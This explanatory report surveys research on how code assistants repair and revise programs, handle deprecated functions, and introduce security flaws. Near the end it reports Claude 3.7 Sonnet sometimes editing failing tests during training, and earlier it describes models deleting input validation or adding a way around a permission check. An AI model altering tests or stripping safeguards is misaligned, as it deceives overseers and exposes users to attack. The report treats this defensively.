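In the login example, a more useful message would be "the server issued this token at 12:00 UTC, but its expiry time is 10:15 UTC", which suggests a mistake in the time calculation.

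### ChatGPT's repairs in 2023

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to repair 157 of its own programs that gave wrong answers. Each request included the problem, the code and a failing test with the expected result. After up to five rounds, 25 of the programs (16%) passed all their tests, 21 of them after the first round. The researchers then gave ten of the unrepaired programs up to ten rounds, and ChatGPT fixed two. One of the other eight had only a small logical error, but ChatGPT did not fix it in any round.

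ChatGPT did better at removing compile errors, which stop a program from being built. It removed the original error from 115 of 156 programs without causing another crash or compile error, but only 40 of those 115 passed all their tests.

It did best on security faults. The researchers gave it 160 vulnerable pieces of code, each with either a warning from the CodeQL scanner or a description of the weakness, and it fixed 143 of them (89%) within five rounds. They checked only whether the weakness was gone, not whether the code still worked. The gap between 16% and 89% is also a poor measure of how much a precise warning helps, because the tasks were so different. Many of the wrong answers came from misunderstanding a hard problem, while fixing a security fault may take only a line or two of extra checking.

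*Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code* (Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of message. One told ChatGPT only that its code had quality issues, and the other added the output of code checkers or the error from running the program. Depending on the language and the kind of fault, ChatGPT fixed about 20% to 60% of the faults.

The repairs also introduced new quality faults, with more after the vague message than after the detailed one. In one example, ChatGPT responded to the vague message by writing an entirely different program, which failed its tests, and to the detailed message by making a small, correct change.

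In a single round, detailed messages worked better than vague ones for problems of style, where the checker identified the line and often gave the solution. Vague messages worked better for wrong answers and slow programs, where the detailed message could be as little as the word "TIMEOUT". Over four rounds on 402 newer tasks, however, detailed messages left far more programs free of faults. The share of programs that passed their tests rose in the first two rounds and then leveled off.

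### Failed attempts in the conversation

An assistant may do worse late in a conversation because of its own earlier errors or because the conversation has become long. To separate these effects, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) placed different numbers of errors in models' histories. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn. Large models that answer without a reasoning step were affected too.

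*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar effect in seven open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions. When the conversation already contained wrong answers, more than 75% of the models' own wrong choices repeated one of them. Some of this overlap would happen by chance, since such questions have few wrong options.

A model can recognize an error and still be influenced by it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle and looked only at cases where the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without the draft. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than they did without the draft.

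These experiments did not involve repairing code. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tested 18 models on 164 short Python problems, with a first attempt and up to five rounds of repair. They described the falling benefit of each round with this formula:

effectiveness of round *t* = *E*₀ × e^(−*λt*)

Here *E*₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt, and *λ* is the rate of decline. For GPT-3.5, *λ* was 1.33, so each round was about a quarter as effective as the one before. Most of the models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

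Models solve the easy problems first, which leaves harder ones for later attempts, so this decline does not prove that old attempts mislead a model. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) gives the same explanation for why GPT-4 gained almost nothing by the third attempt.

For a better test, Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation partway through and gave the model only the original problem again, without increasing the total number of attempts. The share of problems solved rose from 72.6% to 82.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84.1% to 92.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. All nine models compared improved with at least one of the two restart times tested, but the smallest gain was a single problem, and choosing the better restart time makes the benefit look larger. Most of the nine were small models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model in the main test, solved every problem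 within about two attempts, which left almost no errors to fix.

Starting over can also lead an assistant to repeat its mistake. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes a setting in which deleting an agent's failed step and retrying made it repeat the failed command most often and did not raise its success rate. A record of failure may mislead a model, but it also shows what has not worked. A new chat about the expired token would not contain the programmer's objection to turning off the check, so the assistant might well suggest the same fix again.

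### Requests that do not mention the fault

The lowest figure for self-correction comes from a test in which nobody told the models that anything was wrong. In *CodeChat-Eval*, Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026) had eight models write solutions to 542 Python tasks and then revise each one nine times. The revision requests were based on real conversations and included removing comments and avoiding recursion. None was supposed to change the program's results.

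Revisions sometimes repaired programs that were already failing their tests. The highest repair rate was 12.6%, for Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B. These repairs were accidental, since the request was only for some other change, so the rate does not measure how often an assistant fixes an error after being told about it.

The study gives better evidence that revision can break working code. The share of correct programs fell for every model, by 20% on one set of tasks and 27% on the other for GPT-5, and by 67% and 69% for Llama 3.1 8B. Requests to change a program's underlying logic did the most harm, breaking about one in five programs that had worked before.

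Of the 18,395 revisions that failed their tests, most (13,497) had made the requested change, according to the language model used to check them. Its results matched the researchers' own in only 75% of a sample, so the count is approximate. Still, an assistant can do what the latest message asks and break something else, so a programmer who gets one line corrected has reason to test the rest again.

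*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) examines conversations with many different requests, in which a model may drop a requirement from an earlier request. It distinguishes this failure from repeated attempts to repair one fault. As remedies, the study tries repeating the earlier requirements in each message and returning to the last version that worked.

### Security over ten rounds of revision

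In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten secure programs in C and Java, including one that validated login tokens. They asked GPT-4o to revise each program ten times in a row, using one of four kinds of request: add features, improve performance, improve security, or simply make the code better. They then looked for vulnerabilities with several scanners and by hand.

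Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three. In one program, GPT-4o removed a memory bounds check in response to the first request for better performance. This resembles an insecure fix, although the aim was speed.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 24 programs in Python and Java. In each of 96 chains, GPT-4o revised one program ten times in a row. In 43.7% of the chains, the last revision had more scanner warnings than the original program. The table compares the two studies by kind of request.

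| Request | Vulnerabilities in Shukla's study | Chains with more warnings in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Improve performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| Make the code better | 67 | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 28.6% |

Asking for security helped in both studies, but it did not prevent new faults. Security prompts accounted for 38 of the 387 vulnerabilities that Shukla and colleagues found, or about four for each starting program. The code became safer overall in 27% of the security rounds, mainly in the first three, when GPT-4o added missing checks. Later rounds often undid the gain because GPT-4o replaced standard library calls with its own encryption code, added layers that did not fit together, and sometimes used deprecated ciphers.

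The percentages in the right-hand column are less exact than they look. The study was designed to have the same number of chains for each kind of request, which would make the overall rate 41%, not 43.7%.

Some of the increase probably comes from the programs getting bigger. Shukla and colleagues found that a 10% rise in a program's complexity was associated with about 14% more vulnerabilities. Neither experiment had a programmer read the code between rounds and object to bad changes, a step Shukla and colleagues deliberately left out to test a worst case. The results are a good reason not to ask for ten improvements in a row without reading the code, but they are weak evidence about what happens when a user points out one wrong line.

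Chen, Bian and colleagues also tested newer models, counting only the more serious warnings. These warnings increased in 10.5% of chains for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's higher figure of 43.7% includes minor warnings, so the difference does not show that newer models are safer.

### Rejecting changes that remove a check

A scanner can miss the removal of a safeguard. In one chain from *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated users' input before it reached a database. Neither of two scanners raised a warning, because the database commands were still in a safe form. In another chain, the model was asked for an administrator shortcut and added a way around the permission check.

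The researchers built a system that checks each revision instead of relying on the model to preserve such code. Before each revision, it lists the functions and patterns that matter for security, which it finds by name and by tracing how input reaches sensitive operations. It rejects a revision that fails a test, triggers a new scanner warning, changes too many lines or removes an essential item on the list. It then gives the model the reason and lets it try again. If the model fails repeatedly, the system keeps the previous version.

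The team compared this system with simpler protections, using GPT-5-Nano. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the code for weakened security that the scanner could not detect.

| Protection | More serious scanner warnings | More security problems found by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% of chains | 12.5% of chains |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Revision must pass tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
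| Revision must add no scanner warnings | 0% | 20.8% |
| Both tests and scanner | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full system | 0% | 2.1% |

Security instructions made little difference. The full system nearly eliminated the problem, but it completed only 77% of the requested changes.

The scanner alone appears to have made hidden problems more common, but the difference from no protection is only about eight chains out of 96. The researchers suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger rewrites, but they did not test this. The reviewer was also a language model, which may have missed problems or reported false ones. The comparison mainly shows that code can pass the scan even when its security checks are gone.

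### Vague complaints and exact feedback

Experiments that give the same model the same broken programs with different messages provide better evidence on what to tell an assistant. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) repeated one such experiment on 394 Python tasks, giving each model one attempt at each repair.

| Message | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
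|---|---|---|
| Output of the failing test | 60.4% repaired | 66.6% repaired |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Output of a code checker | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Comments in the style of a human reviewer | 50.2% | 56.0% |

The failing test raised the repair rate by only three or four percentage points over the plain complaint. For GPT-4o, the whole advantage came from tasks based on real projects, where it repaired 42.1% with the test and 35.7% without it. On short textbook-style problems, the two messages worked about equally well. In a smaller experiment with Java and GPT-4o mini, there was no significant difference between them.

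The reviewer's comments were less effective than saying only that the code was wrong. GPT-4o mini wrote the comments, so they are not evidence about advice from real programmers, but they suggest that a detailed message can hurt if the details are wrong or irrelevant. For example, a programmer who blames the signature when the token has expired could mislead the assistant.

Feedback from running the code also helped with bugs that require changes in several places. In *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini produced a patch that passed the tests for 35.8% of such bugs when it received the errors from a failed build or test. When it received the whole file instead, the rate was 28.3% and the cost was more than twice as high. The best setup still left 64% of the bugs unfixed. Correcting the login token's time in an older program could also require changes in several places.

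For faults that a tool can describe precisely, *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) found that listing the exact requirements a program had missed, round after round, was an effective way to get them met. "Keep the expiry check on" is such a requirement. It rules out the insecure fix of turning the check off, but doesn't identify what is wrong with the clock.

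Real conversations are consistent with this, though they cannot prove it. In *Developer-LLM Conversations*, Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025) collected 587,568 conversations about code between users and ChatGPT. They sampled 383 messages that came just before ChatGPT produced code without a syntax error. The most common kind, 23% of the sample, pointed out the mistake and asked for a fix. They did not count how often such messages failed, so 23% is not a success rate.

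Tests on models from late 2026 are harder to find. *3DCodeEdit* (2026), which includes a GPT-6 model, tested how well models edit programs that draw three-dimensional objects. The more feedback a reviewer gave on the result, the better the models edited. With full feedback, the success rate of OpenAI's older gpt-oss-120b, which cannot view images, rose from 14.4% to 22.8%. Feedback also helped more than extra reasoning did.

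Stronger models could look at pictures of their own results, but they seldom made changes after doing so. They averaged at most 0.6 rounds of changes when checking their own work, and at least 2.7 with a reviewer. Drawing objects is very different from checking login tokens, but an assistant that reviews its own insecure fix may be even less likely to change it, because users can log in again.

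## Whether documentation, retrieval or automatic checks prevent it

Researchers have tested whether they can prevent these faults by putting current documentation in the prompt, having the assistant search for it, or changing the model itself. If outdated knowledge were the only cause, having the documentation in the prompt would stop the faults. Most of the tests cover deprecated or changed functions. The closest evidence on disabled security checks comes from programs that misuse Java's security libraries.

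### When the documentation contradicts what the model learned

Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for cases where a model learned an old function in training but its prompt contains a notice that a new one has replaced it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on such conflicts, including GPT-4o mini and several sizes of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. The conflicts were based on 270 changes to eight Python libraries. All the changes came from versions released after December 2023, and the models' training cutoffs were earlier.

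For each change, the researchers asked for a short program that used the new or changed function. One prompt contained only a brief description of the change, and the other added the function's documentation. They then calculated two rates:

adoption rate = programs that use the change at least partly ÷ all programs

executable rate = adopting programs that run on the new library version ÷ adopting programs

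Another model, GPT-5 mini, classified whether each program had adopted the change, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers in 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. The table gives averages over the 11 models, calculated from the published results.

| Kind of change | Number | Adoption, description only | Adoption, with documentation | Executable, description only | Executable, with documentation |
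|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function deprecated or removed | 45 | 59% | 95% | 46% | 77% |
| Function modified | 128 | 77% | 87% | 44% | 58% |
| Function added | 97 | 88% | 97% | 38% | 64% |

Across all three kinds, documentation raised the average adoption rate from 74.6% to 92.9% and the executable rate from 42.6% to 66.4%. It helped most with deprecated functions. That test was fairly easy, though, because the prompt named the replacement and asked for a program that used it. A programmer may instead ask for something else and supply a page that contains a deprecation notice, which the model has to apply without being told to.

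Modified functions were the hardest for the models. The name stays the same and only a parameter changes, so code in the old style still looks right. GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the 11 models, produced 87 working programs for these functions with the documentation and 94 without it. But over all 270 changes, its total rose from 153 to 195 with the documentation.

The researchers also told the models to reason first and then check their programs against the documentation. This raised the average executable rate to about 74%. Of the 2,970 programs written this way, 195 still did not adopt the change, and only three of those involved deprecated functions. In one failure, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for NumPy's new function `unique_values` but called the older `unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name.

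Another 781 programs adopted the change but did not run. Of these, 48% failed for reasons unrelated to the change, such as syntax errors, and 27% used wrong parameters. The executable rate therefore makes the influence of old knowledge look stronger than it was. All the models were old by 2026 standards, and many were small.

These results favor the knowledge explanation for deprecated functions, because the models nearly always switched to the new function once they had its name, its documentation and an instruction to check their work.

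### Finding the right documentation

Ashik and colleagues gave each model the right page, but an assistant usually has to find it, and the right page depends on which version the programmer has installed. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 Python problems that each specify a library version, and ran their answers on that version. Most of the versions came out between 2021 and 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training and had to choose among them. In one problem, GPT-4o mini drew a chart with the parameter `bw`, which the specified version of the seaborn library had deprecated.

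The largest commercial models solved 48% to 51% of the problems. The researchers then built a collection of 536 documents, with one to three relevant to each problem, and had a search tool add three documents to each prompt.

| Model | Version specified | Version specified, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% |
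| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1% | 55.2% |

Even with retrieval, the best-performing model, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved only 59.4% of the problems. But the search tool found only about half of the relevant documents on average. Many of the failures could have happened because a relevant document was missing, so they are weaker evidence than Ashik's results that models don't use the documentation they are given.

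Web search did not reliably help either. GPT-4o solved 49% of the problems by answering directly. Agents running the same model solved 24% to 34%, depending on the search service, when they could search the web but not run code. The agents also worked in several steps and used different instructions, so the searches may not have caused the drop. When the agents could also run their code, they solved 33% to 50%.

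Misra and colleagues describe one failure with web search in detail. An assistant called Zencoder had to compute a standard mathematical function, the modified Bessel function of order zero, with PyTorch 1.10. PyTorch has a ready-made version, `torch.special.i0`, and the problem allowed another library if PyTorch's version was missing. Zencoder searched several times but could not confirm that version 1.10 included the function, so it wrote its own. For large inputs, it used this approximation:

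*I*₀(*x*) ≈ *e*^*x* ÷ √(2π*x*)

The relative error of this formula is about 1/(8*x*), or 0.6% at *x* = 20, while the test's tolerance was 0.001%. The built-in function would have given the right answer, and one line of Python would have shown that the installed library included it.

### Security guidance for libraries the model already knows

Lu and colleagues repeated their tests of GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 on 12 Java security tasks, adding several kinds of help to the prompt. Both models could use the libraries but often used them unsafely.

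The researchers collected 2,954 passages, nearly all from official guides and reference pages. The collection also had 20 code examples and 13 short descriptions of common misuses. They tested four search tools, each of which added the five passages that best matched the task to the prompt. One tool matched words. The other three used dense retrieval, which turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the task's. The rates below are shares of valid programs, and some are calculated from the published reductions.

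| Help in the prompt | Misuse, GPT-5.5 | Misuse, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| Instruction to write secure, modern code | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Passages found by matching words | 13.2% | 50.6% |
| Passages found by dense retrieval | 5.6–14.2% | 25.8–29.5% |
| Passages chosen by a researcher | 9.1% | 21.5% |

Dense retrieval lowered GPT-5.5's misuse rate by 22.4 to 31.0 percentage points. A general instruction to write secure code lowered it by 18.9 points, although it contained no facts about Java's libraries. GPT-5.5 could evidently avoid about half of the misuse without any new information, which is hard to explain by outdated knowledge. Llama improved greatly with retrieval but hardly at all with the instruction, so missing information, or the lack of an example to follow, probably mattered more for that model.

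### Telling a model what to avoid

Lu and colleagues also restricted the search to one kind of passage at a time.

| Passages in the prompt | GPT-5.5, valid | GPT-5.5, misuse | Llama 3.3, valid | Llama 3.3, misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference pages | 98.2% | 23.1% | 85.3% | 45.7% |
| Official guides | 99.5% | 14.0% | 79.9% | 39.4% |
| Code examples | 100% | 10.5% | 97.5% | 21.4% |
| Descriptions of misuse | 94.1% | 0% | 85.1% | 29.5% |

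When given the descriptions of misuse, GPT-5.5 wrote 1,016 valid programs, and the researchers found no misuse in them. Reference pages helped least with both models.

A likely reason is that a reference page describes what a function does and what inputs it takes, while a safe program often needs a step that the programmer didn't request, such as the name check in a TLS connection. The model has to infer from the page that this step is needed. A description of the misuse states the fault, the danger and a rule for avoiding it, which makes the missing step an explicit requirement. Lu and colleagues similarly attribute much of the misuse to security requirements that the task doesn't state.

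There were also only 13 descriptions, compared with 1,269 reference pages. The search returned five passages, so it was much more likely to find the relevant description than the relevant reference page. That could explain part of the difference even if both kinds of text were equally useful.

GPT-5.5's result of zero covers only the 13 misuses that the researchers looked for in the programs. The 13 descriptions came from the same list, so the test could not show whether GPT-5.5 would avoid other misuses. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the test included only 12 jobs. The descriptions lowered GPT-5.5's misuse rate by 14.2 points (95% interval 1.6 to 30.6) compared with a search of the whole collection by the same tool.

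Seven passages in the collection came from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers. They covered general principles of security and cryptography. The researchers considered seven too few to test separately, so they did not measure the effect of OWASP's guidance alone.

Many faults are known in advance, so a list of them can still be useful. A team could add "never turn off the expiry check" to the instructions that its assistant receives with every request. But the models in this study were writing new programs, so the study did not test whether they would follow such a rule when a programmer pastes in an error raised by the expiry check.

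### Replacing a deprecated call while the model writes

For deprecated functions, a program can correct the model's output directly. Wang and colleagues, who measured deprecated calls in seven models, also tested two repairs. Both rely on their list of 145 old functions and replacements. The first works as follows:

1. The model completes a line of code, such as one that calls `torch.lstsq`.
2. A program looks up the function on the list. It also recognizes abbreviated names, such as `pd` for the library pandas.
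3. If the function is deprecated, the program deletes its name and everything after it, and writes the replacement, `torch.linalg.lstsq`.
4. The model continues from there and fills in the function's inputs.

The researchers tested this on prompts from newer code where a model had still called the old function. Depending on the model, 85% to nearly 100% of the repaired lines called the replacement. Some failures came from step 4. In one, the program correctly wrote `tf.saved_model.load`, but the model then added `_meta_graph_def`, producing the name of a function that does not exist.

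In the second repair, the program adds a comment to the code naming the deprecated function and its replacement, and the model rewrites the line. This fixed 26% of the lines for the smallest model and 97% for GPT-3.5. It was less effective than the first repair for all six open models. The first repair was impossible with GPT-3.5 because OpenAI does not let users intervene while the model is writing.

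A repaired line can call the right function and still be wrong. Only 20.5% of GPT-3.5's repaired lines exactly matched the original programmer's line, ignoring the names given to the results. With the open models, the first repair produced exact matches for 31% to 48% of lines. A line can work without matching the original, but the researchers did not run the code, so the share of working lines is unknown.

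Both repairs also need someone to keep the list up to date. Neither would catch the insecure fix to the login token, because `verify_exp` is a current setting with no replacement.

### Editing the model's weights

Retraining a model for every library update would be very expensive. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to change only the weights (the internal numbers adjusted in training) that lead a model to call a particular deprecated function. They applied ten existing methods to three small open models, using prompts for which each model had consistently called a deprecated function.

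A good edit should work on prompts other than the one used to make it, without changing the rest of the model's behavior. The researchers tested each edited model on the original prompt, a reworded version, a different program that had led to the same outdated call, and unrelated code. The best existing method, AdaLoRA, corrected the original prompts almost perfectly but also changed many unrelated answers.

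The researchers then developed a version called AdaLoRA-L. It identifies the layers of the model that matter for library functions in general and leaves them unchanged. It edits only layers that matter mainly for the function in question. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, the largest of the three models. The first three rows show how often the model used the replacement function, and the last shows how often its answers to unrelated prompts still contained the expected function.

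| Test | Before editing | AdaLoRA | AdaLoRA-L | Wang's first repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2.7% | 98.1% | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| Reworded prompt | 5.1% | 89.5% | 90.8% | 84.4% |
| Different program, same old call | 2.6% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 97.2% |
| Unrelated code | 99.3% | 49.2% | 88.1% | 99.2% |

AdaLoRA-L caused far less damage than AdaLoRA, but about one unrelated answer in nine still had the wrong function. On different programs, it was also less reliable than replacing the name. Its clearest advantage was in writing the whole line correctly. On the original prompts, 63.9% of its lines matched the programmer's exactly, compared with 22.8% for Wang's repair. On different programs it lost that advantage, with 21.4% matching compared with 22.8%.

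Lin and colleagues prefer editing the model's weights, partly because it is more convenient for the user. An edited model answers in one pass, whereas Wang's repair checks the answer only after the model has finished, and may then have to run the model again. However, editing requires access to the weights, which ChatGPT users don't have.

### Programs that work but still call deprecated functions

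Testing whether code runs can miss deprecated functions, because they still work. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to adapt 82 programs from one set of library versions to another. They scored each answer on a lenient test, which required only that the code work, and on a strict test, which also required that it make no deprecated calls.

The researchers tested the model on its own and with three additions. The first was retrieval. The second, a mixture of experts, added small trained modules for different library versions and chose among them for each task. The third was a stored memory of earlier patterns for each set of versions. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

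| Method | Lenient test | Strict test | Working programs with a deprecated call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 64.63% | 42.68% | 18 of 53 |
| Retrieval | 67.07% | 43.90% | 19 of 55 |
| Mixture of experts | 80.49% | 50.00% | 25 of 66 |
| Stored memory | 74.39% | 45.12% | 24 of 61 |

The mixture of experts did best on both tests, but its score fell from 80.49% to 50.00% when deprecated calls counted as failures. It produced 13 more working programs than the plain model, but programs with deprecated calls made up seven of that increase. A team that looked only at the score that allows deprecated calls would see a large improvement and miss most of the remaining problem.

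The old program in the prompt probably contributed, since models tend to follow the code they are given. When the model wrote 82 programs from scratch, seven of the 25 working programs contained deprecated calls, compared with three of 23 with retrieval. That difference is too small to prove much, but it is consistent with documentation helping more when the prompt contains no old code.

Retrieved text can also introduce mistakes. In one task, the program had to calculate two statistics, skewness and kurtosis. With retrieval, the model called the skewness function twice, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the retrieved examples caused the error.

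### Deprecation warnings as errors

A check outside the model can catch a mistake regardless of why the assistant made it. Python hides most deprecation warnings by default, but running a program with the option `-W error::DeprecationWarning` turns them into errors. A test that runs code that calls `utcnow()` on Python 3.12 or later then fails, even if the function returns the correct time.

This method catches only calls that the tests run. It also misses functions that a library's developers have deprecated in the documentation without adding a warning to the code. In a program with hundreds of dependencies, some errors will come from other people's packages, so a team may need to make exceptions for those at first.

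The setting also creates a new error message for the assistant to remove, which it could do by replacing the old call or by adding a line that hides the warning. Reviewers should therefore be as suspicious of a new warning filter as they are of a disabled security check. Nobody appears to have measured how many deprecated calls this setting keeps out of finished programs.

### Rules that flag disabled checks

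Static analysis can find many insecure fixes without running the program, because the code that turns off a check is often easy to recognize. The rules from Astral and GitHub described earlier flag `verify=False` in Requests calls. A team can write a similar rule for `verify_exp` and `verify_signature` in PyJWT calls, and require a person to approve any change that sets either to false. Lu and colleagues recommend keeping static analysis and human review even when the assistant has good guidance, because neither model was reliably safe with every kind of passage.

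Which rules an automatic check applies matters more than how many warnings it removes. Misra and colleagues ran formatting tools on code from three assistants. The average quality score of Cline's programs, for example, rose from 1.06 to 2.64 out of 10, but the share of programs that passed their tests did not change for any of the assistants, because the tidier code still called the wrong functions.

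A security scanner can also be too narrow, as the SCAFFOLD-CEGIS experiment showed. A rule that looks for `verify_exp` would likewise miss a leeway of 7,200 seconds, which lets a token work for two hours after it expires.

### A test that an expired token is refused

A test of the login system's behavior can catch both of those changes. In this example, `read_token` is the login system's own function for checking tokens:

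```python
def test_expired_token_is_refused():
    claims = {"sub": "user-17", "exp": int(time.time()) - 3600}
    token = jwt.encode(claims, key, algorithm="HS256")
    with pytest.raises(jwt.ExpiredSignatureError):
        read_token(token)
```

The test creates a token that expired an hour ago and passes only if the login system rejects it as expired. It fails if someone sets `verify_exp` to false or adds a leeway of two hours. It still passes with a reasonable leeway of 60 seconds.

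The first test would not find the original time zone fault, because it calculates the expiry time itself. Finding the fault takes a second test that issues a token with the program's own code and checks that the token expires in 900 seconds. The second test has to run with the clock set to a time zone other than UTC, because the faulty code gives the right answer in UTC.

Tests can also help an assistant fix its code. When a model's first answer in GitChameleon 2.0 failed, Misra and colleagues gave it the error from a short test and let it try again. On a fuller set of tests that the models never saw, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 48.5% to 63.4%, a larger gain than it got from retrieved documentation.

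The models improved even more on the test they were shown. GPT-4.1 mini went from 50.0% to 79.3% on that test and from 44.2% to 68.0% on the hidden ones, so the gap roughly doubled. An assistant given only a login test may likewise write code that passes only that test, which is a reason to give it the expired-token test too.

An agent that can edit the tests could still get past a failing one by changing it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did in training. Keeping the security tests in files that the agent cannot change prevents this.

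## What harm has been traced to such code

A flaw in a model's test answer harms nobody unless somebody uses the answer. It becomes a risk once it is in released software, and does damage if an attacker exploits it. Researchers have collected thousands of flawed test answers but have traced only dozens of published vulnerabilities to code assistants. No public report appears to trace an attack to a security check that an assistant turned off or to a deprecated function that it suggested.

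### Library versions with known flaws

An outdated version of a library can do more damage than a deprecated function because it brings the library's flaws into an otherwise correct program. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang and colleagues describe a working program for which a model chose version 41.0.3 of Python's `cryptography` library. That version installs without warning and has seven known vulnerabilities.

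The researchers collected version numbers from comments in the models' code and, in a second test, from a separate list of the libraries that each program needs. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Comments: libraries given a version | Comments: tasks with a known flaw | List: libraries given a version | List: tasks with a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 46.2% | 6.5% | 28.1% |
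| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 50.7% | 8.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.8% | 36.7% | 59.2% | 44.3% |

With comments, 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks had at least one vulnerable version, depending on which of the ten models was used. Between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions were rated high or critical in severity.

Outdated knowledge does not explain all of this. Where a model gave no version, the researchers assumed the newest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases also had known flaws. In its lists, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only about 176 of 2,728 library uses, yet 281 tasks had a vulnerable version, so at least 105 of those tasks must have involved a newest release. The 18-point gap between GPT-5.4's two results therefore better reflects the effect of its own version choices than the full 46.2% does. Qwen3-30B gave more versions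 in its lists than in its comments, and its lists also had more vulnerable tasks.

The rates would probably be lower for Python libraries in general, because the study included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. A program may also never use the faulty part of a library. And many of the outdated versions would not have reached released software. When the researchers ran programs from another benchmark with the versions the models chose, only 6% to 49% passed their tests. The others often failed because the libraries would not install.

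Asking the models for safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version limits from an outside source greatly reduced the number of known flaws. But in the Java tests, GPT-5.5 wrote much safer code when told to. Without outside data, models seem better at using a library safely than at choosing a safe release of it.

### Scans of code written for real projects

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports potentially insecure patterns in 5,142 commits (saved batches of changes) that AI agents wrote across 1,643 public projects. These patterns made up 4.7% of the problems found, while 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain. Some of the insecure patterns would become dangerous only if someone later changed the surrounding code.

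*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) comes closer to the faults at issue here. The study scanned 675 security-related pull requests, or proposed code changes, from AI agents. Twelve came from the coding tool Cursor and were still awaiting a decision from project maintainers. Five of those 12 had vulnerabilities, and the scanner's findings included five certificate validation errors, a category that covers faulty certificate checks as well as disabled ones.

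Most changes by agents seem to make no difference to security. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that nobody had commented on and found that 98.53% left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged. That figure would include a pull request that fixed one vulnerability and added another.

### How the Vibe Security Radar traces a flaw

The best count of flaws in released software is Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which the university's Systems Software & Security Lab started in May 2025. It is based on advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities. Many of these have a CVE number, an identifier from a public list of known vulnerabilities. According to the method page of the Vibe Security Radar, the process works roughly as follows:

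1. The software collects advisories from public databases and looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
2. It traces the faulty lines back to the commits that introduced them, using `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line.
3. It searches those commits for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or a bot's email address.
4. A language model studies the fix and judges whether the AI-marked commit caused the vulnerability.

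The last step is needed because an AI-marked commit may have changed the same file without causing the flaw. Georgia Tech SSLab says in its README that the initial screening has a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five of the cases that pass should not have. Another model, with access to the project's history, then investigates the cases that pass. The lab gives no error rate for this final stage and warns that the results may contain errors.

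### The count for March 2026

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives the Radar's counts as six for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. The March count covers only about three weeks and is part of a total of 74, which The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* dates to March 20. By March 24, the dashboard's total was 78, of which 43 were high-severity or critical.

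Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told The Register that the count was a lower bound and not a ratio. It equals 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories the lab had scanned by then, but AI's share of the vulnerabilities could be higher because the lab could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories. In the cases it did not count, the lab had found no sign of AI, which does not prove that people wrote the code.

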